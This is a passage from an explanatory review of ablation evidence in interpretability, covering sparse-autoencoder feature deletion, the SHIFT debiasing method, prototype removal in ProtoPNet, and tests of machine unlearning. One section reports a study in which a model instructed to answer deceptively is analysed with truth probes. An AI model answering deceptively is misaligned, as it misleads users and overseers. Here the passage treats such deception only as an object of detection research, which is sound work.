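Deleting a group of features can have a much larger effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B four tasks that it had to work out from examples in the prompt. In one, the examples paired trigger words with a label (for instance, "produce" and "smell" with "find"), and the model had to give the right label when the trigger words appeared among distractors. The researchers selected features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and met a similar requirement across different sets of prompts. They then deleted these features all at once at the last token, keeping the SAE's error in place.

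The test used only examples that the intact model got right, so accuracy started at 100%. With a TopK SAE, deleting nine features lowered accuracy on the label task to 18.4%. Deleting nine control features with similar frequency and strength lowered it only to 93.6%, averaged over 20 draws of controls. The table gives accuracy after deleting the selected features, then after deleting the matched controls. Matryoshka SAEs learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time, in nested dictionaries.

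| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from a repeated sequence | 95.7 / 98.3 | 65.1 / 95.7 | 64.3 / 95.8 |
| Give the label for trigger words | 76.5 / 93.4 | 18.4 / 93.6 | 19.9 / 94.7 |
| Apply a rule about made-up words | 71.3 / 94.4 | 47.1 / 95.7 | 17.9 / 92.1 |
| Translate a word | 89.9 / 98.7 | 72.9 / 98.2 | 66.0 / 97.5 |

Deleting the selected features had a larger effect than deleting the controls in all 12 cases, but how much larger depended heavily on the SAE. On the label task, with the same model, layer and selection rule, deleting the 25 features selected from the ReLU SAE had a moderate effect, while deleting the nine selected from the TopK SAE would have led a researcher to conclude that the task depends almost entirely on them.

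The researchers deleted the nine features together, so these results also don't show that each one is necessary. The results don't show what the features do, either. Some features were on the lists for several tasks, so they may support something general, such as following a pattern in the prompt, rather than matching labels.

Hoang and colleagues then deleted features one at a time and compared the effects on the logits across prompts. They used the SAE's reconstruction in both runs, with and without the feature, so that reconstruction error could not contribute to the difference. Deleting a feature pushed the logits in a consistent direction for only three of the 239 features selected for the four tasks. The researchers point out that a feature that helps with copying should raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Tracking a single word's logit across prompts could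 therefore miss such a feature even when the task depends on it.

### Features that move a probe but not the answer

Tiwari and colleagues instructed their model to answer deceptively. Deleting the features that mattered only to their truth probe changed the probe's readout by 24% in relative terms but flipped few of the model's True-or-False answers. Deleting the features that the probe and the model shared changed the readout by 5%. A researcher who judged the deletions by the probe would have picked the set with less influence on the answers.

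This mismatch arose partly because they ranked features for the probe by alignment, |w·dᵢ|, which ignores how strongly a feature is active. Deleting a feature changes the probe's score by fᵢ(w·dᵢ), so deleting a well-aligned feature that is rarely active makes little difference. Deleting 16 features chosen for both alignment and activity flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features and 13% for 16 shared ones. A probe can therefore help find features that the model uses, if researchers also consider when those features are active.

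In a test of 800 statements, deleting the shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The model's accuracy was 40% because it had been instructed to deceive, and deleting the features did not raise it. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features supply evidence for answering "True". That is narrower than a concept of truth or honesty, and the flip rate alone wouldn't have shown the difference.

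### The same deletion in another SAE

If a feature is part of the model, an SAE retrained with a different random seed should contain a feature whose deletion has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed, then paired up their features so that the directions in each pair were as similar as possible overall.

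Li then deleted a feature, separately deleted its partner, and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 11.9% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41.3% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 69.9% | 368 of 640 |

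No pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the pairs. These controls show that the test isn't lenient, but they are weak, because random directions rarely line up closely enough to have a chance of passing.

Similar directions aren't enough to make two deletions equivalent. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the two directions (1 if they are the same), ρ the same measure for the features' strengths across the image, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. At the edited layer, the squared difference between the two deletions, as a share of the first, is

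1 + r² − 2rcρ

The limit for passing is an error of 0.25. With r = 1 and c = 0.95, a pair whose strengths match well (ρ = 0.95) has an error of 0.195. If the features are active on somewhat different parts of the image (ρ = 0.8), the error is 0.48. This calculation correctly predicted the final result for about 99% of pairs. However, one pair was well within the limit at the edited layer but consistently failed at the output, so the calculation can't fully replace running the rest of the network.

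Splitting doesn't explain most of the failures. Li tried to reproduce each deletion with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features, which should work if that SAE had just split the feature. This raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 of 2,560 in the first setting, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the third. Many deletions therefore remove something that the other SAE doesn't isolate in any simple way.

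It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Li trained each SAE on 4,000 images (about a million vectors for DINOv2), while Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on more data might agree more often. The share of passing pairs also varied so much between settings that no single figure describes how stable SAE features are.

### Removing a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant cue

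Marks and colleagues used feature deletion to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong thing. Their method is called SHIFT, for sparse human-interpretable feature trimming:

1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's accuracy.
2. Inspect the text that activates each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Delete the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further with those features deleted.

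They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The classifier, built on Pythia-70M, had to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could learn to use gender instead of profession. Marks and colleagues found 67 influential features, judged 55 of them irrelevant, and deleted those. They then measured accuracy on a balanced set in which gender did not predict profession. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relationship. The last column gives accuracy on the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handled worst.

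| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features deleted, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons deleted | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The rise in accuracy from 62% to 88% is unusually good evidence that the classifier had relied on gender. Most ablations make a network worse at something, which general damage can also do, but damage is unlikely to raise accuracy this much. The classifier also did not go back to using gender when it was trained further on the same biased data, in which gender predicted the answer perfectly. This suggests that little easily usable information about gender was left. Ablating neurons worked less well, even though the researchers chose the neurons using labels from the balanced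 set, which SHIFT doesn't need.

However, Bias in Bios may be too easy a test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that deleting only the ten features from the embedding, the model's first step, gave 85.6% accuracy. These features respond to individual words. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84%. These are gains of 23.7 and 22.1 points, but deleting all 55 gained only 26.6, so the two gains overlap almost completely. We would expect this if the later features get their information about gender from the embedding.

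The post also describes a much simpler fix that doesn't use an SAE. Removing pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training a classifier gave 93.7% accuracy. The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Researchers need to know what the irrelevant cue is to remove it from the text, whereas SHIFT could in principle reveal one that nobody had noticed. Bias in Bios can't test that advantage, because the researchers introduced the gender bias themselves.

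Later work turned SHIFT into a test of SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) scores an SAE by how much of the possible improvement a deletion achieves:

score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy when trained on balanced data − accuracy before)

For the original experiment, this would be (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The benchmark can also use a probe for the irrelevant cue to choose features, so no one has to inspect them.

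Karvonen and colleagues included a version of this test in their benchmark. They argue that setting features to zero is a stricter test than steering, because strengthening a few of a concept's features can be enough to change behaviour, while deletion removes the concept only if researchers have found all of its features. For most designs, deleting a fixed number of features worked less well in larger dictionaries. The pattern remained when they varied how many features they deleted, so it wasn't just because a fixed number is a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that feature splitting and absorption are the cause. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved with size on Gemma-2-2B but had no such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

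This benchmark applies a probe to the SAE's output and doesn't run the rest of the language model. A high score therefore shows that the SAE isolates a concept well, but not that the model uses the concept.

SHIFT's results on the original dataset remain competitive with those of newer methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) selects features with a different technique and reports similar or slightly better accuracy on profession, with accuracy on gender again close to 50%. But it used the same biographies, so it doesn't address the objection that they are too easy.

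### Part of the model or part of the dictionary?

An SAE's features and its error always add up exactly to the activation, because the error is defined as whatever the features leave out. Marks and colleagues therefore treat both as parts of the model's own computation. But the sum would be exact for any dictionary, even a random one, so it can't show that the model divides up its activity the way the SAE does.

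A successful intervention on SAE features doesn't prove that the SAE has found the model's own concepts, because partly random SAEs can do as well as fully trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while fixing either the encoder or the feature directions at random values, or keeping the directions close to where they started. They then tested whether the features could be used to change one fact about a city without changing others, for example putting Paris in Japan while its people still speak French. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. This test swapped features between inputs instead of deleting them.

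Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mostly found the most common features. Real activations may not be structured like these artificial ones, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly the wrong features.

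However, more than half of the features in Li's third setting had equivalents in all four other SAEs, which would be hard to explain if features were only accidents of training. Some features probably approximate something in the model well, and the proportion that do seems to depend on the layer and the SAE.

If removing the vector f·d changes behaviour much more than matched controls do, the model was relying on that activity for those inputs, whichever SAE picked it out. The choice of SAE does matter for inferring that the model relied on the concept in the feature's name. That inference can fail, as when deleting the "short" feature in Gemma-2-2B affects spelling through a part of the feature that its name leaves out.

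The meaning of a null result depends much more on how much of the concept the feature captures. If the feature captures the whole concept and is active wherever the concept is present, then unchanged behaviour after the deletion is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't need the concept, unless there is a backup. If the feature captures only part of the concept, the rest may be in other features or in the SAE's reconstruction error, and the result is little evidence about the whole concept. Researchers can check whether the concept is still present by training a new probe on the activations after the deletion, including those for words on which the deleted feature was never active.

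## What does removing a prototype show in a model built on prototypes?

The prototypes in some image classifiers are certainly part of the model, unlike a sparse autoencoder's features. Researchers can calculate exactly how removing a prototype changes a score.

### How ProtoPNet works

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known model of this kind, ProtoPNet. An ordinary image network first turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each patch. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. If d is the distance between a patch and a prototype, their similarity is

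s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 patches. A linear layer with no constant term then adds up the results:

score of class k = wₖ₁s₁ + wₖ₂s₂ + …

The model recognises 200 species of bird using 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. Training first moves prototypes close to patches from their own species and away from patches of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of its species, so researchers can display every prototype as a piece of a real picture. Finally, it refits the weights and pushes those that link a prototype to other species towards zero.

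In one ProtoPNet example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for similarity to a stored woodpecker head and 4.392 for similarity to a stored wing. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same networks without prototypes.

### Calculating the effect of a deletion

Deleting prototype j lowers the score of class k by exactly wₖⱼsⱼ. Prototypes don't feed into one another and no later layer can respond, so the direct effect equals the total effect and there is no self-repair.

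Suppose a species has three prototypes, each with a weight of 1. Two are nearly identical red heads and the third is a wing. The strongest rival species scores 6.0.

| Change | From head 1 | From head 2 | From wing | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10.3 | Right |
| Head 1 deleted | 0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 | Right |
| Wing deleted | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0 | 7.8 | Right |
| Both heads deleted | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Wrong |
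| Head 1 deleted, weight of head 2 raised to 1.95 | 0 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | Right |

Deleting the prototype head 1 lowers the score by 3.8, exactly what that prototype contributed. But that drop doesn't measure how much the classifier depends on the red head, because head 2 still detects it.

Measuring the interaction between the two deletions doesn't reveal the duplicate either. Deleting both heads causes a drop of 7.8, the sum of the separate drops of 3.8 and 4.0, so the interaction is zero, as it always is in a model that only adds, whether or not the prototypes duplicate each other. Refitting the weights does reveal the duplication, as in the last row.

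In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) removed one prototype from a bird classifier and chose new weights. The weight of another prototype for the same species rose from 5.0 to 9.0. In another example, the prototype whose weight doubled looked fairly different from the removed one, so researchers can't always spot a substitute by eye.

Setting a prototype's weight to zero without refitting the others can itself do damage. A prototype gives some similarity score even to images that lack its part. For example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 on that species' head prototype and 1.447 on a Brewer's sparrow head prototype. Deleting a prototype removes this background score from its species on every image, which puts that species at a disadvantage against the others. In a test where volunteers chose an average of 81 prototypes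 to remove from a bird classifier, accuracy fell by 6.4 points when Donnelly and colleagues only zeroed the weights, and by 0.5 points when they also refitted the weights of the remaining prototypes.

The calculation is exact only if all information must pass through the prototypes. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built on prototypes that also has residual pathways around them. The paper tests which route matters by clamping the prototypes, and reports that they help keep the model's output stable when a text is reworded.

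### Prototypes that repeat one another

Duplicates are common in ProtoPNet, partly because each prototype belongs to a single species. If two species both have pale bellies, each needs its own prototype for them, and training pushes the two apart. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, therefore compared prototypes by their scores on the training images instead of by their distance:

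similarity of p and q = 1 / Σ (sₚ − s_q)²

One merging method combined eighteen prototypes from seventeen species into a single prototype that stood for a belly brighter than the wings. With one type of underlying network, merging 2,000 prototypes into 400 gave 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a ProtoPNet trained with 400 from the start. Merging prototypes at random also worked surprisingly well, even after half of them were gone. The researchers briefly refitted the model after each round of merging, so these results show how much the remaining prototypes can take over. They don't show that the deleted ones contributed little.

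The number of prototypes a designer chooses can also change how important the same cue looks. *Beyond Patches* (2025) tested the removal of the most important concepts from a related model and found that accuracy tended to fall further when the model had fewer prototypes.

### Prototypes that mix several cues

Deleting a prototype that appears to show a bird's head may also remove the model's response to other parts, or remove its response to a different part instead. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) checked which part of the bird each prototype matched in new photographs of its own species. They counted a prototype as consistent if the same part, such as the eye or the breast, lay within the matched region in at least 80% of the photographs. Only 15 to 32% of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed, depending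 on the underlying network. They also found that refitting the last layer can give a prototype a negative weight for its own species. Deleting such a prototype raises the species' score, although its picture suggests that it should count in the species' favour.

Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, show a prototype that responds to the head in some photographs and the wing in others, so deleting it removes part of two cues. They split such prototypes by copying the weights, then training the original on one cue and the copy on the other. They worked with PIP-Net, a later design that encourages each patch to match only one prototype. Splitting the ten most mixed prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90, while accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Purity is how often the most common bird part appears in a prototype's closest patches. On artificial pictures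 of birds, however, accuracy fell as they split more prototypes. Splitting a prototype before deleting it would give a cleaner test, but it would also slightly change the classifier being tested.

Early attempts to remove background prototypes had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues noticed that a prototype usually showed background if its closest training patches came from several species, and they proposed pruning such prototypes automatically. In 2020, Rymarczyk and colleagues found that around 30% of the prototypes this rule removed showed meaningful parts of birds or cars. A part that several species share also has close patches from several species, so the rule removes prototypes of shared parts too. If accuracy falls after this pruning, the cause may be the loss of these shared parts.

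Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) tested the rule again in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. The rule removed about 108 of 2,000 bird prototypes, and average accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. The remaining prototypes overlapped with the background about as much as before, so the pruning did not achieve its purpose. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the pruned prototypes still played a significant role in classification, but the evidence is weak. The fall in accuracy is smaller than the variation between their four runs (standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.8 points), and accuracy rose slightly on a set of ten kinds of animal.

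### The network beneath

A prototype only takes patch vectors as input, so deleting one doesn't change what the underlying network encodes. In *But that's not why* (2022), Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues found that about 206 of a ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes showed patches that contained no part of the bird. Some had substantial weights, so the model was using them.

They compared two remedies. Masking removed these prototypes from the decision. For revision, they kept the prototypes but trained the model further with a penalty that pushed prototypes away from the rejected patch vectors. They repeated this training as new background prototypes appeared.

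| | Accuracy before refitting the last layer | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 77.8% |
| Background prototypes masked | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| One round of revision | 73.2% | 74.5% |
| Five rounds of revision | 73.9% | 74.9% |

Masking the background prototypes barely reduced performance after refitting, so the model used them without depending on them. But after the first round of revision, between 38 and 77 prototypes again showed background, and none showed the same patch as before. The patch vectors evidently still encoded background, and some prototypes had moved to other parts of it.

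After five rounds, no prototypes were left entirely off the bird. Gerstenberger and colleagues conclude that the model now uses only features of the bird, but that conclusion is too strong. Huang and colleagues point out that a vector from a deep layer doesn't necessarily describe only the patch at its own position, so a prototype whose picture shows a wing could still respond partly to the branch behind it. The larger loss from revision is a poor measure of how much the background mattered, because the penalty ruled out wider regions of the activation space, which may also have held useful information about the birds.

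Donnelly and colleagues put coloured squares on the training photographs of 100 species, with a different colour for each, and asked volunteers to remove the prototypes that showed squares. The validation photographs had no squares, so the 0.5-point change in accuracy is weak evidence of how much the model had relied on them. Showing the model birds with another species' square would have been a better test.

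For one volunteer who had found all the obvious cases, the researchers also tried an older method that retrains the network with a penalty for using rejected prototypes. After retraining, 21 prototypes still focused on squares. The squares were still in the training photographs, and the penalty discouraged the network from using them but did not prevent it.

### Necessary in one model, replaceable for the task

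Donnelly and colleagues' own method, Proto-RSet, asks whether any good set of weights can do without a given prototype. It keeps the underlying network and the prototypes fixed and considers every set of last-layer weights that fits the training data nearly as well as the best set, w*. In most of their experiments, this means a loss at most 10% above the minimum. Statisticians call such a collection of near-equal models a Rashomon set. Finding it exactly would be hard, so the method approximates the loss near w* by

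loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

where the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from w*. To remove prototype j, the method requires its weight to be zero and looks for a member of the set that satisfies this. It follows from the formula that the smallest possible rise in loss is

(wⱼ*)² / (2(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)

If this exceeds the limit, the prototype can't be removed. Removing a prototype that has a near-duplicate raises the loss only slightly if the duplicate's weight is adjusted to compensate. Suppose two prototypes each have a weight of 1, and H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.95 elsewhere. Zeroing one weight alone raises the loss by 0.5, but adjusting the other weight as well cuts the rise to 0.049. Removing both prototypes raises the loss by 1.95.

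Donnelly and colleagues applied Proto-RSet to a model that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories. The model had 21 distinct prototypes, and the researchers judged ten of them unwanted because each either didn't focus on the lesion or repeated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine of the ten, and test accuracy went from 70.4% to 71.0%. It then reported that the tenth could not be removed. When the researchers removed all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

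The 57.9% comes from a model that had lost all ten prototypes, so it shows that the model needed this one once the other nine were gone. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary ablation gives, because the remaining weights were free to adjust. But it doesn't show whether the model needed the prototype while the other nine were still there. If some of the nine could have replaced it, removing the prototypes in a different order might have left a different one as essential.

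The researchers then added 25 prototypes, picked at random from the patch vectors of the training images, without retraining the underlying network. Nine of these focused mainly on the background. This time Proto-RSet could remove those nine and all ten of the original unwanted prototypes. The resulting model had 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as the original.

The model therefore needed the tenth prototype given the other prototypes it had, but different prototypes could have replaced it for this task. A doctor who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model can't diagnose skin lesions without relying on something irrelevant, when it only lacked suitable alternatives.

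The second result doesn't show that the model has stopped using the irrelevant cue, though. The replacements come from the same underlying network, and a vector from the middle of a lesion may also carry information about the skin around it. To test that, researchers would have to change the surrounding skin in the images and see whether the diagnosis changes.

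## If a model stops showing knowledge, has it lost it?

Removing a prototype leaves the network beneath it unchanged, so a classifier can stop using a cue it still encodes. The same problem arises in machine unlearning, which tries to remove information, such as a person's private details or a copyrighted book, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers have a legal reason to do this because Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased.

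Researchers usually judge unlearning by behaviour, counting material as forgotten if the model can no longer answer questions about it. People who ablate a concept make much the same inference when they conclude from a change in behaviour that the concept is gone.

### Suppression and removal

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, defines the ideal result of unlearning as a model trained from scratch on everything except the forgotten data. The goal is to match that model's outputs as closely as possible. The survey distinguishes methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to stop it from showing, which it calls suppression. After suppression, the model may still encode the data. The survey classifies deleting SAE features as suppression.

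Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard for removal. Suppose a model has to forget that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the model's weights before unlearning would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterward would be the same in both cases, apart from random variation. If θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning and Y the correct answer, this means

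I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity helps in guessing the other. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the model's knowledge.

A model could meet the first standard but fail the second if it behaved exactly like a retrained model while still storing the year in a form that no question brings out. An ordinary ablation always fails the second because it leaves the weights alone. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four small models about fictional authors, then suppressed SAE features for those authors. In Llama 3.2 1B, with the largest dictionary, this raised the model's loss on the target author about six times as much as on the others. But the effect lasts only while the SAE is running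 inside the model, and they warn against presenting it as certified deletion.

A single person is also hard to target with an SAE. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) point out in *Neuralyzing the Trace* that SAE training mainly rewards reconstructing whatever makes activations vary most. In a Qwen model, the three strongest directions in background text carried about 329 times as much energy as the three strongest left in text about the target authors once the background was removed. Training therefore does little to push an SAE to form a separate feature for one author. Zehavi and colleagues found that deleting the features of ordinary SAEs damaged the knowledge they wanted to keep almost as much as the knowledge they wanted to suppress.

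### A model that stops writing French

In 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* tested whether deleting a feature removes what a model knows or only changes what it writes. The study deleted features specific to one language from Gemma 3 and measured how well the model could still produce, understand and translate that language. Translation helps separate understanding from production, because translating from French requires understanding it and translating into French requires producing it.

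Deleting a single French feature made the model less likely to write in French but didn't affect its comprehension of French or its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The study concludes that understanding French and tending to write it depend on different mechanisms, and that deleting SAE features is "shallow". It also suggests that other methods, including fine-tuning, might work the same way.

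The model therefore needed the feature to write French, at least in these tests, but not to understand it. Someone who had tested only writing might have concluded that the model no longer knew French. General damage is also unlikely to explain the loss, because the comprehension and MMLU scores were intact.

Such a feature may select the language of the output. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one SAE feature can switch the language a model writes in, with up to 90% success. A model may need such a feature to write French even if the feature contains no French vocabulary or grammar.

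The evidence that the two abilities have separate mechanisms is weaker. In the experiment, one deletion impaired production and spared comprehension, but a double dissociation would also require a deletion that does the reverse. Production might be easier to disrupt, since a model writing French has to rank French words above English ones at every step.

Comprehension may also depend on French features that the study left in place. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) deleted several French features in Gemma 2 2B, an earlier model. Deleting them together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects, so the features seem partly redundant. This didn't happen with other languages. The loss can't show whether the model got worse at understanding French or at producing it, because predicting the next word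 of a French text requires both.

### Putting the missing activity back

If a model has only suppressed knowledge, restoring the right internal activity might bring it back. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this with image classifiers in *Suppression or Deletion*. They define deletion as removing a class's representation from every layer, and suppression as leaving it in the middle layers while hiding it at the output.

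They started with a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of photographs and fine-tuned it to recognise ten classes. They then applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one class, which was birds in one dataset and gas pumps in another. For each method, they did the following:

1. They used an SAE to find the features in a middle layer that best identified the forgotten class, 20 for birds and 40 for gas pumps. Deleting these features from the original model lowered its accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point.
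2. They showed the same photograph to the original model and the unlearned one, and recorded the strength of each of these features in both.
3. They changed each feature in the unlearned model to

   new strength = unlearned + 10 × (original − unlearned)

4. They let the remaining layers of the unlearned model run and recorded its answer.

The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for four of the methods, before and after restoring the features at layer 10, the deepest layer tested.

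| Unlearning method | Birds, unlearned | Birds, restored | Gas pumps, unlearned | Gas pumps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the pretrained model without the class | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Train with random labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Fine-tune | 46.9% | 94.0% | 0% | 84.7% |
| Reset layers (EU-K) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At this layer, accuracy recovered to more than 80% on both datasets for eight of the 12 methods. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress a class but that resetting layers deletes it. They attribute the retraining result to robust features the model had already learned from its pretraining photographs.

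Both conclusions are open to doubt. The missing information comes from the original model, so recovery doesn't show that the unlearned model had kept any of it. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found that fine-tuned models often go back to their earlier behaviour when they receive the original model's activations at a middle layer. They caution that this doesn't show where fine-tuning made its changes, since the later layers may be unable to override those activations. The multiplier of 10 adds to this concern. If a feature has a strength of 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one, the formula sets it to 15.5, almost eight times its original value.

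The retraining result is also strange because the model answers "bird" when its bird features are strong, even though its retraining included no photographs with that label. Pretraining can explain why it has those features, but not why it gives that answer. Perhaps such a large edit pushes the activity so far from the nine other classes that only the tenth is left. An equally large edit to features unrelated to birds would test this.

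The 0% for resetting layers doesn't show that the concept was deleted either. The edit adds bird features whether or not the unlearned model has any of its own, so a failure means that the later layers don't turn the added features into the answer "bird". The model's own activations might still identify birds, and a refitted probe would test this more directly. When restoration succeeds, it shows that the later layers can still use the concept if it is supplied, but the unlearned model may not have the concept or use it in normal operation.

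### Wrong answers or no answers

A model can also fail a knowledge test because it has stopped working properly. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) investigated this in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model. Such models start with masked text and fill it in over repeated steps instead of writing one token after another.

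Researchers tried to make a model forget what it knew about computer security. At each of three layers, they chose the 64 SAE features that were most active on security texts relative to general texts. They then fine-tuned the model to reduce its activity along those features' directions while preserving its other answers. Unlike an ablation, fine-tuning changes the weights, so the effect remains after the SAE is removed. For comparison, they did the same with 64 random directions and with the directions of 64 randomly chosen SAE features. Random guessing would score 25% on the security test.

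| Directions suppressed | Security questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Selected SAE features | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Suppressing the selected features brought the model close to guessing, but most of the drop seems to come from general damage rather than successful forgetting. Suppressing random SAE features caused almost four-fifths of the same drop, and suppressing the selected features did the most harm to general knowledge. When Seo and Kim asked the model to write its answers to 100 security prompts, it returned nothing for 91 with the selected features suppressed and for 90 with random directions suppressed.

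At this strength, suppressing the selected features lowered accuracy by 5.5 points more than suppressing random directions (95% interval 3.1 to 7.9). With much weaker suppression, averaged over three training runs, the selected features had no more effect than random directions. They had less effect than random directions adjusted to have the same initial influence on training, but more than random SAE features.

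Seo and Kim also found that the features most associated with security changed as the model filled in its text. Using each stage's own set of features did not clearly work better than assigning those sets to the wrong stages. Targeting features strongly associated with a subject can be a poor way to remove that subject.

### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little more and checks whether the knowledge returns. Early versions measured how quickly the model relearned the forgotten material itself. Deeb and Roger point out that this speed is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model that has lost a fact can also learn it again. If relearning takes 50 training steps, the model may have kept the fact or may have learned it from scratch.

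They therefore split the forgotten facts into two groups, T and V, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help anyone guess the other. They retrain the model on T and test it only on V. If the model now gets V right, the information must have come from its weights, because the retraining never supplied it. This can work because unlearning may have taught the model a general habit of not answering, which retraining on T reverses.

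One of their datasets consists of major events of the twentieth century and the years in which they happened. They made Llama 3 8B forget the dates, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. They repeated this with two other sets of facts from pretraining and three unlearning methods, and measured

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

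The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Most of the information had therefore stayed in the weights. Even when unlearning was strong enough to ruin the model's other knowledge, retraining still recovered much of what the model was supposed to forget.

The recovery rate should be compared with the rate guessing would give, which isn't zero. If the original model scores 80% on questions with four options, a model that guesses would score 25%, a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of 70.4%, which restores 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing. The conclusion still holds, but the rate slightly overstates the recovery.

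The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on randomly generated birthdays, applied the three unlearning methods, and ran the same test. For two of the methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which could be little more than guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a superficial way that is easy to undo. Many unlearning studies use invented facts so that researchers don't have to account for what the model already knew. Those studies may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts learned in pretraining.

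When the facts in V return, the unlearning had suppressed them, and whatever it disrupted was replaceable. When they don't return, that is weaker evidence that they are gone. Deeb and Roger note that each fact could be hidden in a different place, in which case retraining a model on some of them might not bring back the others. They tried to create such a case by hiding some people's birthdays while keeping other people's accessible. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, so the test can detect at least some selective hiding. The test doesn't suit skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent parts.

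### Does the test teach the answers?

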